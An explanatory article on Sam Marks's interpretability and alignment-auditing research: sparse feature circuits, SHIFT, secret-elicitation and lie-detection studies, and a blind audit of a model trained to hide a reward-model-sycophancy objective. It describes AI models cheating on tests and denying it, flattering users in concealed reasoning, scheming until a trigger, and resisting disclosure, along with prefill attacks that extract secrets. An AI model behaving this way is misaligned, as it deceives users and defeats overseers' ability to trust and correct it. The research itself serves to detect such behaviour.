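# Sam Marks's research on feature circuits and alignment auditing, and his MATS mentorship

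## Judging a model by its thinking: Marks's aim and his work with MATS fellows

Samuel Marks is an AI safety researcher who leads the Cognitive Oversight team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Much of his research is about how to tell whether an AI system is safe when its answers alone are not enough to determine this. He also mentors in MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a program that pairs early-career researchers, known as fellows, with established AI safety researchers.

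Marks was himself in the summer 2022 MATS cohort, according to the program's profile *Sam Marks*. That cohort was the program's first at full scale, with 31 fellows and seven mentors. He later worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, as a postdoctoral researcher under David Bau at Northeastern University. In September 2026, writing in a personal capacity, he said that developers can nudge AI systems toward better behavior but have no method that robustly aligns them. He said he does safety research in the hope of making extinction-level outcomes less likely. *Are We Cooked?* (Revkin, 2026) reprinted the statement.

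A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it on a vast body of text, then fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of examples, so that it acts as an assistant. The model processes text through many layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called an activation. The activations contain whatever the model has computed about the text so far, but people can rarely interpret the individual numbers.

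A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a tool for making activations legible. It is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

activation ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a direction, which researchers call a feature, and each a is the strength of one feature. The dictionary may hold tens of thousands of features, but for any one activation nearly all the strengths are zero. A feature often matches a concept that a person can name, and researchers usually identify the concept by looking at the texts on which the feature is strongest.

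Researchers test tools like this on model organisms, which are language models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, such as keeping a secret. They then check whether the tool finds that flaw.

Most checks on language models are behavioral, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. Suppose a model has to write a program that passes automatic tests. It writes code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers, but would fail on anything else. The model internally represents the code as a cheat, but denies cheating when a user asks. Behavioral oversight can use only the test results, the code and the denial, which all look clean if the trick is too subtle for the reviewers. Cognitive oversight examines the computation that produced the code for signs that the model represented it as a cheat while writing it. MATS, in its profile *Samuel Marks*, gives the team's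 goal as finding out whether there is "anything suspicious about the cognitive processes" behind a behavior.

### When looking inside should pay

Marks made the case for this approach in a July 2025 essay on how interpretability researchers should choose their problems. He begins by conceding that a model's inner workings matter only insofar as they affect how it behaves. Most people, he points out, would choose an AI doctor that is right 99 percent of the time over a fully interpretable one that is right 95 percent of the time. So in his view, interpretability is worthwhile only if it produces models that behave better.

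Developers can usually train away a fault they can observe, using ordinary machine learning. They need inputs and a signal that separates good behavior from bad on those inputs, such as labeled examples, expert demonstrations, or a grader that scores each attempt. An optimizer then adjusts the network until it does well by that signal. Marks concludes that where a problem is easy to provoke and easy to spot, methods that read a model's internals will probably do worse than the best ordinary method. He applies this rule to a popular line of work in his own field, in which researchers use examples of a behavior such as flattery to find a matching direction in the activations, and then push the model away from it. Researchers who have those examples could train on them instead.

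*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which MATS lists among the research of its winter 2025 cohort, gives the rule some support. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues used SAEs to build classifiers under difficult conditions: scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAEs won on some individual datasets, but the researchers found no way of adding them to standard methods that consistently beat the standard methods alone. The standard methods also worked from activations, so the result counts against SAEs as a tool more than against examining a model's internals.

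Interpretability should pay, then, where something structural blocks the ordinary recipe. Marks describes two such obstructions, one for each ingredient.

Sometimes overseers cannot judge the episode in front of them. In the case of the cheating program, the reviewers have the code but cannot see the trick, and the model could reveal it but does not. Marks also gives an invented example in which a chatbot praises a user's joke after reasoning in rot13, a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places. The decoded reasoning shows that the chatbot judged the joke stale and decided to flatter the user anyway. The visible reply contains no sign of this, and Marks thinks future models may reason in forms that are harder for people to read.

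At other times developers cannot obtain the data needed to tell a good model from a bad one. In the traditional example, a model with aims of its own behaves perfectly until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a security company published as a challenge. It would take the factors as a sign that it is running in the far future and that the time is right to act. Its developers cannot supply the factors, and on every input they can supply, it acts like an honest model. A more ordinary example is a classifier whose training examples all contain the same misleading cue. Marks and coauthors built SHIFT for this problem, as a method of removing the cue's influence from inside the network.

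An obstruction shows only that ordinary training will struggle. As Marks acknowledges, interpretability may not do better. For it to help in the case of the cheating program, the model must also have knowledge that would help its overseers and that they can't get by asking. How often that happens is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on how cleverly overseers can ask. Marks's aim is also more modest than the phrase "right for the right reasons" suggests, since in practice he would settle for ruling out egregiously wrong reasons.

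Marks's team is open to any technique that achieves cognitive oversight, whether or not it involves reading a model's internals. The team uses white-box methods, which need access to a model's activations or weights, and black-box methods, which use only text inputs and outputs, such as good ways of interrogating a model about its motives.

Other researchers go further than Marks and hold that only interpretability could catch a capable schemer, a model that deceives in pursuit of a plan, because it would behave almost exactly like an honest model. Smith and Chughtai (2025) point out that many of the problems with building deception detectors apply just as much to asking a model whether it lied as to interpretability. For example, testing any detector requires examples of real lies, which are hard to identify because a false statement can also be a reflex or an honest mistake.

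### The Anthropic stream at MATS

Fellows who want to work with Marks use a single application to apply to him and ten other mentors. MATS's page *Anthropic* lists all eleven in one joint stream, MATS's word for a research agenda with its own mentor or group of mentors. The others include Ethan Perez, whose team works on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned, and Trenton Bricken, who works on getting Claude to audit models automatically.

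The program opens with a pitch session, where mentors propose projects and fellows may propose their own. Fellows then have about a week to try projects before they submit their preferences. From the second week, each fellow has a project, and the mentor who pitched it becomes the primary mentor. Other mentors in the stream sometimes join. The mentors want people who can run many experiments quickly.

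The main MATS program is full time and lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Most fellows work in Berkeley and some in London, and MATS tells them to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. Fellows who show promise can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts about 80 percent of applicants got one. Fellows in the Anthropic stream often use the extra time to finish a paper as first or joint first author.

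Marks's work with fellows goes back at least to the summer 2024 cohort. For that cohort, MATS lists a paper that turns SHIFT into an automatic test of SAE quality. The fellows Adam Karvonen and Can Rager wrote it with Marks and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda.

### Projects with fellows and other collaborators

The project most relevant to Marks's argument tests whether an auditor can extract what a model knows but will not reveal. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of model organism built for these tests. Bartosz Cywiński did the work as a MATS fellow, with Marks and Arthur Conmy as main advisers. The "Taboo" model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. Another model follows an instruction written in Base64, a scheme that encodes text as letters, digits and symbols, but refuses to reveal the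 instruction. The "User Gender" model gives advice that fits a man, or in another version a woman, but denies knowing the user's gender. A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It guessed the secret from a conversation with the model keeping it and whatever one elicitation technique had found.

The best techniques needed no access to the model's internals. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model completes it. In a variant, the model writes the user's side of the conversation, where its training in secrecy has less effect. When prompts demanded the secret outright, the auditor using these attacks succeeded over 90 percent of the time with the Base64 and gender models. The attacks did much worse on Taboo, because fine-tuning had strongly suppressed the secret English word, but they improved when the auditor asked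 for the word in another language.

White-box techniques helped too, but less. The team tried SAEs and the logit lens, which converts an activation from the middle of the network into the words the model would be most likely to output if it stopped there. A model can refuse a direct question without representing the secret internally, and then its activations reveal little. An earlier draft reported that white-box techniques did far better on Taboo, but the team later traced this result to its training data. It had fine-tuned the model without mixing in unrelated chat, which biased the model's activations toward the secret in general. The revised version uses at least ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-keeping data. Anyone who tests interpretability tools on model organisms risks the same problem.

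All this weakens the idea that a reluctant model calls for interpretability, but doesn't refute it. Cywiński and colleagues concede that an ordinary conversation of several turns might uncover these secrets, and Marks expects more capable models to resist such tricks better. False confessions are another problem. The researchers could check the auditor's guess because they knew each secret, but an auditor who feeds a real model the opening words of a confession can't check the rest that way.

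A later MATS project, which Marks also co-authored, used models with naturally occurring secrets instead of artificial ones. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese open-weight models, whose developers train them to censor topics such as the Tiananmen protests of 1989. These models often assert falsehoods but sometimes answer correctly, so they do have the knowledge. The team asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions and scored the answers against more than 1,500 reference facts. The most reliable ways to raise truthfulness were having the model continue a text without the chat format, showing it examples of truthful answers, and fine-tuning it on honesty data about unrelated subjects. No technique eliminated the false answers, but when the researchers asked a censored model to judge its own answers, it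 identified the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did.

Marks's group at Anthropic had found something similar in November 2025. Rowan Wang, Marks and colleagues compared methods for making models honest and for detecting their lies, using 32 model organisms according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly digest of papers. Fine-tuning on generic examples of honesty raised the honesty rate from 27 to 65 percent, according to the summary *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*. Asking a model separately whether its own statement was a lie achieved an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random truthful statement, so guessing scores 0.5.

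*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reports a discouraging result for purpose-built detectors. The project was for MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Marks was not an author. The team fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half of their lie types and tested them on the rest. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, barely above the same models with a plain prompt. The detectors seem to have learned the surface features of each setting, since they ​transferred between settings that looked alike. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompting and no such training.

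Scores like these mean little unless the models were lying. A model fine-tuned to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue, and the fine-tuning may have changed that belief or just trained a verbal reflex. In *Did you lie?*, a 2026 study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving tested seven families of model organisms for beliefs that contradicted the models' statements, and found little evidence of them in most families. This makes both the good and the bad detection results hard to interpret. The evidence of lying is stronger for the censored Qwen models, because their occasional correct answers show that they have the knowledge, though not that they have it in mind when they say something false.

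Inoculation prompting addresses a different problem, which is that training data can teach a model bad habits along with good ones. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues including Marks rewrite the training prompts to openly request the bad habit. If the data contain code that cheats on its tests, the prompt asks for code that works only on those tests. The idea is that training a model to cheat on request makes it less likely to learn to cheat unasked, and the request is left out when the model is in use. The method, which doesn't involve examining the model's internals, reduced the unwanted behavior across four settings without much loss of the wanted skill. Prompts that drew out more of the behavior before training worked better, so developers can use that test to choose among prompts.

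The method may partly hide misalignment rather than remove it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines Daniel Tan and colleagues' version, which they applied to models trained to write insecure code. Such training tends to make a model malicious on unrelated subjects too, and Tan's team reduced this effect by adding a line that called the model a malicious, evil assistant to every training example. GPT-4.1 models with this inoculation still gave misaligned answers under various other standing instructions, including benign ones. The experiment does not cover the four settings that Wichers and colleagues used, but it illustrates a problem for behavioral oversight, which misses flaws that appear only under instructions nobody thought to test.

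One of Marks's studies fits poorly with his own argument. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks had language models screen job candidates. Simple instructions against bias had seemed to work in earlier tests with less detailed prompts. But when the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent, interview rates for candidates of different races and genders differed by up to 12 percent. Karvonen and Marks presented this as a natural case of unfaithful reasoning, in which a model's written explanation doesn't mention race or gender. They then used a simple synthetic dataset to find the directions in the activations that track race and gender, and neutralized those directions while the model ran. This reduced the gap to below 2.5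 percent in every case and typically below 1 percent, and the models performed about as well as before.

An employer can observe this kind of bias, though, by changing the names on otherwise identical applications, so by Marks's rule ordinary methods should be able to fix it. In his July essay he left the study off his list of problems for interpretability. He wrote that he found this use of interpretability compelling but could not justify it within his framework, and that he was less confident in this case that he had considered every strong method that doesn't use the model's internals.

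## Sparse feature circuits and the SHIFT method

In April 2024, Marks posed a problem that he thought captured most of the technical difficulty of cognitive oversight. Two classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, give the same answer on every example their developers have, but one does the intended task and the other does a different task. The developers have to work out which is which.

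Marks called this "discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers." A description of the task in ordinary language, such as sorting factual statements into true and false, defines a full range of inputs with correct labels, D. The classifiers C₁ and C₂ agree on an ambiguous part of that range, Dₐ:

C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every input x in Dₐ

The two classifiers can disagree outside Dₐ, and one of them is more accurate over D as a whole. The developers must identify that classifier from inputs in Dₐ and both classifiers' activations on those inputs. They have no labeled example on which the classifiers disagree, because it would reveal which one is more accurate.

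In the hard version of the problem, the developers have no classification data from outside Dₐ. In the relaxed version, they have unlabeled inputs from outside Dₐ, so they can see where the classifiers disagree but not which one is right. Both versions allow unrelated text, such as the language model's original training data. Marks preferred the hard version because he was unsure that developers would have many inputs from outside Dₐ in practice.

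Marks offered SHIFT as a solution to a simple case of the hard version. SHIFT depends on first finding a feature circuit, the set of features and links that causes a particular behavior.

### How to find a feature circuit

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, start from an SAE's sum of features for an activation x and add whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, as an error term ε:

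x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ + b + ε

Here f is a feature's strength, v is its direction and b is a fixed offset. Including the error makes the two sides exactly equal, so the researchers can treat every feature and every error as a node, or component, of the model without changing what the model computes.

They then estimate how much each node matters. Take the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers," and let m be the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is." A node's indirect effect is the change in m when the model reads "The teacher" but the researchers force that node, a, to the value it has on "The teachers":

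IE = m("The teacher," with a set to a_patch) − m("The teacher")

Here a_patch is the node's value on "The teachers," and a_clean is its value on "The teacher." An exact calculation needs a separate run of the model for every node, which is too slow for a large dictionary. A gradient, the rate at which m changes as the node changes, gives an estimate for all nodes at once:

IE ≈ (gradient of m with respect to a) × (a_patch − a_clean)

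As an example with invented numbers, suppose m is −2.0 on "The teacher." A feature for plural nouns has strength 0 there and 3 on "The teachers," and the gradient is 0.4. The estimated effect is 0.4 × (3 − 0) = 1.2. If setting the feature to 3 and rerunning the model gives m = −0.5, the true effect is 1.5. The estimate is too low because the gradient grows as the feature gets stronger.

Integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two values, which takes more computation. If the average is 0.5, the estimate becomes 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Marks and colleagues used this method with ten points because the simpler estimate was too low in the model's earliest layers.

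The researchers average each node's effect over many inputs and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute value. Links have a separate threshold. To estimate the effect of a link from an earlier node to a later one, they multiply the change in the earlier node, the gradient of the later node with respect to the earlier one, and the gradient of m with respect to the later node. If the earlier node also acts through nodes in between, they subtract the effects of those routes to avoid counting them twice.

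To check a circuit C, they fix every node outside it at its average value and calculate its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

In this formula, m(C) is the average score with only the circuit working normally, m(M) is the score of the full model, and m(∅) is the score with every node fixed at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit accounts for all the model's performance. To measure completeness, the researchers ablate the circuit instead and apply the same formula to the rest of the model. The ideal result is 0, because nothing outside the circuit should be able to do the task.

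The team first tested subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a language model with only 70 million parameters. A feature circuit with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance. When the team built circuits from neurons, the individual numbers in an activation, it took about 1,500 to account for half. Ablating a few nodes of the feature circuit destroyed the model's ability to do the task, while the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons.

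The comparison somewhat favors the features, because an error node contains many numbers and a neuron only one. The team therefore also tested circuits without error nodes. Performance fell sharply when they removed the errors from the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to.

The circuit that the team could label by hand also explained much less. For sentences such as "The girl that the teacher sees has," they chose a threshold that left 86 nodes, with a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning the circuit accounts for only about a fifth of the model's performance. The circuit handles the grammar in a sensible way. Some features track whether "girl" is singular or plural and favor the matching verb. Others mark the boundaries of the clause "that the teacher sees," which helps the model match the verb to "girl" despite the intervening "teacher."

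### Removing gender from a profession classifier

SHIFT stands for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. It has four steps:

1. Find the feature circuit behind a classifier's accuracy on its training data.
2. Have a person inspect each feature and judge whether it is relevant to the intended task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant features.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still ablated.

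Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could label it perfectly by learning either profession or gender. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations and tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier had mostly learned gender: its answers matched the person's gender 87.4 percent of the time and their profession 61.9 percent of the time. In its worst group, it got the profession right only 24.4 percent of the time.

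The circuit had 67 features. To interpret each one, the researchers looked at the texts that activated it most strongly and the words it made more likely. They kept a feature for words related to nursing, for example, and rejected one for female-related words in biographies of women. They judged 55 features irrelevant. Ablating these raised accuracy on profession to 88.5 percent, and retraining the linear classifier on the same biased biographies raised it to 93.1 percent. A classifier trained on balanced data scored 93.0 percent, though it was somewhat more accurate on its worst group.

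In the final version of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) added Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, and judged 43 of the 46 features in its circuit irrelevant. The table gives the results for both models as percentages. For gender, 50 percent is ideal because it means the answers contain no information about gender.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
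|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Neurons chosen using balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
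| Features chosen using balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

Ablating random features had almost no effect, so the choice of features matters. On Gemma, SHIFT removed the gender signal but also damaged the classifier, which became competitive only after retraining.

The concept bottleneck was the best competing method that had no access to balanced data. Its classifier uses only a biography's similarity to each of 20 words that the researchers chose, such as "hospital" and "tenure." On Gemma, it performed better than SHIFT before retraining but worse afterward.

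In two other comparisons, the researchers used the balanced data to pick the neurons or features most responsible for the gender signal. This worked badly for neurons, apparently because the same neurons also helped identify the profession. The researchers abandoned a version of SHIFT with hand-picked neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

Marks's original problem was to compare two classifiers, but the experiment had only one to judge. He thought this made the task harder, if anything. He noted that SHIFT used only the list of features in the circuit and not the links between them, so its success isn't evidence that the links are correct.

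### Objections

In 2024, Marks wrote that if a lab were going to release a superintelligence in 12 months, someone who wanted to make the release safer through interpretability should spend the time refining and scaling up SHIFT. A later critique, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, found that the biographies were too easy a test to support much confidence in the method. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased training data, then training a classifier on Pythia's early activations, gave 93.7 percent accuracy and 89.2 percent in the worst group, which matches SHIFT with retraining. At the later layer that SHIFT used, deletion gave only 86.5 percent.

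Most of SHIFT's benefit also came from features for individual words. Of the 55 ablated features, 10 came from the embedding layer, before the model combines each token with its neighbors. Ablating those 10 alone gave 85.6 percent accuracy and 72.3 percent in the worst group. Ablating the other 45 alone gave 84 percent and 58.5 percent.

A respondent to the critique agreed with its main point and worried that SHIFT might succeed here only because it amounts to deleting gendered words, in which case it could fail wherever deletion fails. The respondent still thought SHIFT had the advantage of being able to reveal a misleading cue nobody had noticed, whereas deletion requires knowing about the cue in advance. Marks has said elsewhere that he is not sure interpretability is useful for discovering such cues. He was impressed instead that SHIFT could remove a known cue without labeled data that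 separates it from the intended one. But deleting words doesn't need such data either, so this test gives little reason to prefer SHIFT.

A commenter on Marks's 2024 essay also objected that SHIFT might be closer to solving the relaxed version of the problem than the hard one, because the team had interpreted the features using a broad collection of text, which presumably included people other than male professors and female nurses. Marks replied that he strongly expected the features to be about as easy to interpret from the ambiguous biographies alone. Those biographies could not rule out that a feature responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but he thought that hypothesis was crazy. He conceded that ruling out such alternatives could be a serious problem with larger models and subtler behaviors.

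Marks himself raised the most serious difficulty. Suppose one classifier labels statements by whether they are true, and another by whether smart humans think they are true. The two agree on every statement that people can judge reliably. Marks expected that researchers could find the features behind each classifier's answers but would completely fail to interpret them. A feature for "true" and a feature for "true according to smart humans" would be strong on the same texts, at least those that people can check, so researchers who interpret the features from such texts would face the same ambiguity they had with the classifiers. SHIFT avoided this problem because anyone can recognize a feature for female names.

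One remedy he suggested was to interpret a feature by its role in circuits. *Sparse Feature Circuits* includes an automatically generated catalog of thousands of circuits, and Marks hoped that seeing every circuit a feature takes part in would make the feature easier to interpret. But he called the catalog "pretty slapdash" and said the team had no good way to measure its quality.

He also proposed working on problems where suspicious features would be easy to recognize, mainly measurement tampering. For example, an AI system might guard a diamond that people check on through a camera. One classifier predicts whether the diamond is there, and another predicts whether it appears on the camera. They agree until someone tampers with the camera. The second classifier's answer always depends on the camera, so its circuit should contain camera features that the first doesn't need. Redwood Research,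 an AI safety organization, had published a benchmark of such cases, which fits the relaxed version of the problem. Marks thought it was a good test for interpretability as a field, and worried that tools that failed it would also struggle elsewhere.

### Larger models and later methods

Pythia-70M was tiny even in 2024, and its SAEs missed 1 to 15 percent of the variation in its activations. Nobody can judge whether the information the SAEs miss is relevant, so SHIFT could fail to remove a misleading cue contained in it.

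Better SAEs seem to help. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the biographies test with SAEs specialized for a particular subject, and accuracy in the worst group rose from 76.0 to 88.5 percent without retraining. However, the researchers used the balanced data instead of human judgment to choose which features to ablate. The result shows that specialized SAEs separate gender from profession more cleanly, but it doesn't show that a person could have picked the right features.

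A language model may be able to replace the human judge in SHIFT. Karvonen, Rager and their coauthors used one as the judge when they turned SHIFT into a test of SAE quality in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024). The model judged most of the selected features interpretable. SAEs' scores with and without its filter had a correlation of 0.81, so the judgment step made little difference, at least for ranking SAEs.

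Finding the circuits is harder to scale. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes significant problems in taking the original method beyond Gemma-2-2B. In June 2026, Yin, Wei and colleagues introduced an alternative that needs less computation, CircuitLasso, in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. It records activations while the model runs normally, then uses regression to predict each later feature from as few earlier features as possible. This avoids computing gradients through the language model, but it finds statistical dependencies and doesn't measure causal effects directly. The team reran SHIFT on Gemma-2-9B, which is more than a hundred times the size of Pythia-70M but still far smaller than the leading assistants. CircuitLasso achieved comparable accuracy with much less computation.

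In July 2025, Casademunt and colleagues, including Marks, extended the idea to language model training with concept ablation fine-tuning. Researchers identify directions in the activations that correspond to unwanted concepts, then ablate those directions throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without relying on those concepts. SHIFT instead edits a classifier that has already learned the wrong cue. Inoculation prompting has a similar aim to concept ablation fine-tuning but changes the training prompts instead of the activations.

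The critique of the biographies test called for experiments on concepts that matter more for safety. One suggestion was to separate flattery from correctness inside a reward model, which is trained to imitate human ratings.

### Whether features are the right units

The original case for feature circuits rested partly on the poor performance of neurons in comparisons with features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that those comparisons used the wrong neurons. Each layer of a language model contains a block called an MLP, which computes a list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, and then mixes the results to produce its output. Earlier comparisons used the mixed output, while Arora and colleagues used the numbers before mixing. Applying the nonlinear function to each number separately favors storing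 distinct information in each.

They repeated the verb-agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits built from neuron activations before mixing were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the output. With a better method for estimating effects, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the remaining gap with SAE features. Neurons also need no extra training and leave no error term, since they are part of the model.

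This undercuts the claim that features give much smaller circuits, and it suggests that the neuron comparisons for SHIFT were also too weak. But SHIFT also needs units that a person can sort into relevant and irrelevant, and a small circuit may not provide them. In the original study, human raters gave random features an average interpretability score of 52.8 out of 100, against 32.6 for random neurons. Among the units most important to the biographies classifier, features scored 81.5 and neurons 36.0. Those ratings covered the older choice of neurons, and Arora and colleagues have some evidence that theirs are interpretable too. In a task where the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, they found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from the city to the state, and could change the model's answer by altering those neurons.

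Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI raise a more basic concern in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They warn that circuits built from learned features may partly reflect the researchers' chosen abstractions rather than the model's own mechanisms. They instead trained models in which most connections between neurons are zero. Circuits for simple Python tasks were about 16 times smaller in these models than in ordinary models of similar ability. The circuit for closing a quotation with the right mark needed 12 nodes and 9 links. However, such models are very inefficient to train, and the team thinks they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

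In an online discussion, Marks agreed that SAEs are more like clustering, a general way of finding patterns in unlabeled data, than a method that will discover the directions a model really uses. SHIFT can work even if SAE features aren't those directions, as long as the features separate the misleading cue from the intended one and a person can tell which is which.

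## A model with a hidden objective, and four teams that looked for it

SHIFT starts from a known task and a suspected misleading cue, but someone checking a language model before its release usually doesn't know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues practiced this kind of check, which they call an alignment audit. An alignment audit systematically investigates whether a model that seems well behaved is pursuing aims its developers did not want. They trained a model to have a secret aim, then asked four teams of researchers who didn't know the aim to find it.

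### What counts as a hidden objective

They define a model as having an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing that objective across a wide variety of settings, including ones absent from its training. In this sense, an ordinary chatbot has the objective of being helpful. The definition concerns only behavior, so the model need not represent the objective internally. It may also have conflicting objectives. An objective is hidden if the model generally does not disclose it when asked.

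The hidden objective was reward-model sycophancy. Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model scores responses by imitating human ratings. Reward models make mistakes. A reward-model sycophant does whatever it believes reward models rate highly, even when it knows users would not want it.

Such a model is easy to confuse with one that has only picked up some habits. Suppose a reward model gives recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate, and two chatbots trained on its scores both put chocolate in sushi. One has only learned to add chocolate, while the other has learned to seek high scores from reward models and adds chocolate because it has learned that this raises them. Nobody could tell the two apart from their recipes. But if both chatbots were then given text saying that reward models also favor blocks of computer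 code, only the second should start adding code where it serves no purpose. The classifiers in Marks's earlier problem also agree on every available example, but here the researchers could create inputs on which the chatbots disagree.

### How the team built the model

Marks and Treutlein started from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and a list of 52 invented reward-model errors. These included preferring recipes with chocolate, preferring Python code with unconventional variable names, and marking down answers that recommend seeing a doctor. Another Claude model wrote 522,670 documents set in a fictional world where researchers at Oxford had discovered these errors. The documents included paper abstracts, company memos, webinar transcripts and a food blogger's post. The fictional background used for them emphasized that the errors do not reflect what users want.

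After training on the documents, the model assigned an average probability of 90 percent to the right answers on a multiple-choice test about the fictional research, compared with 42 percent for the original Haiku. The trained model had learned about the errors but was hardly more likely to exploit them.

The team then trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52 errors, first with about 74,000 example conversations and then with reinforcement learning, using a simulated reward model that really had those 47 errors. They dropped every example conversation where one of the other five could have come up, and the simulated reward model gave no reward for exploiting those five. They also trained the model not to disclose its objective, which reduced the share of answers discussing reward-model errors under hostile questioning from 39 to 3 percent.

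The team divided the number of answers that exploited an error by the number that could have. The table shows the average rates as percentages.

| Stage of training | 47 trained errors | 5 held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23 | 17 |
| After the documents | 21 | 20 |
| After the example conversations | 33 | 34 |
| After reinforcement learning | 37 | 45 |

The original model scores above zero because some of its recipes contain chocolate anyway. The training aimed for the rise in the middle column. The rise in the last column is the evidence of an objective, because nobody had rewarded or demonstrated those five behaviors. The only link between adding chocolate to a recipe and ending a poem with a comment on the poem is that the documents describe both as behaviors that reward models score highly. Training a model in 47 separate habits probably wouldn't produce the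 other five.

Another test used errors that did not appear in training. The model read several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered reward-model preference, and then answered a question about a different article. To check that the model had not simply become more suggestible, the team attributed the preference to other groups, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers, in some versions. The original Haiku and the model trained only on the documents adopted the preference about equally often whether it was attributed to reward models or to others. During later training, the model increasingly favored the preferences of reward models.

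When the team repeated the training without the documents, the model behaved sycophantically much less often. This suggests that the model's knowledge of the errors links the trained behaviors to the new ones. But the finished model exploited the held-out errors in fewer than half of the answers where it could, so it only loosely fits the word "consistently" in the definition.

### The blind game

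A strict information barrier separated the team that built the model from the four that audited it. The auditors first had about a day to look for anything concerning. They would then learn of one odd behavior, ending poems with a stanza about the poem itself, and have up to two days to explain it and list other behaviors with the same cause. This behavior was one of the five held-out errors, so the training conversations contained no examples of it. To succeed, a team had to attribute the behavior to the model's knowledge of reward-model errors and identify more than 90 percent of the 52 errors.

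Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data, much as a developer's own auditors would. The largest sample held 4.5 million passages, and about one in 10,000 was a synthetic document about the errors. A team that found one of these documents could easily get the full list of errors by searching for more or by asking the model about the Oxford study. The hours in the table therefore show how long each successful team took to find the first one.

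| Team | Access | Route | Hours with someone at work | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Inspected the SAE features active on a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviors | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Cataloged odd behaviors using SAEs and prefill attacks, then found a feature for reward-model errors | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, training data, no SAEs | Drew out telltale terms with prefill attacks, then searched the data | 6 | 10 |
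| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find the objective | Over 14 | Over 70 |

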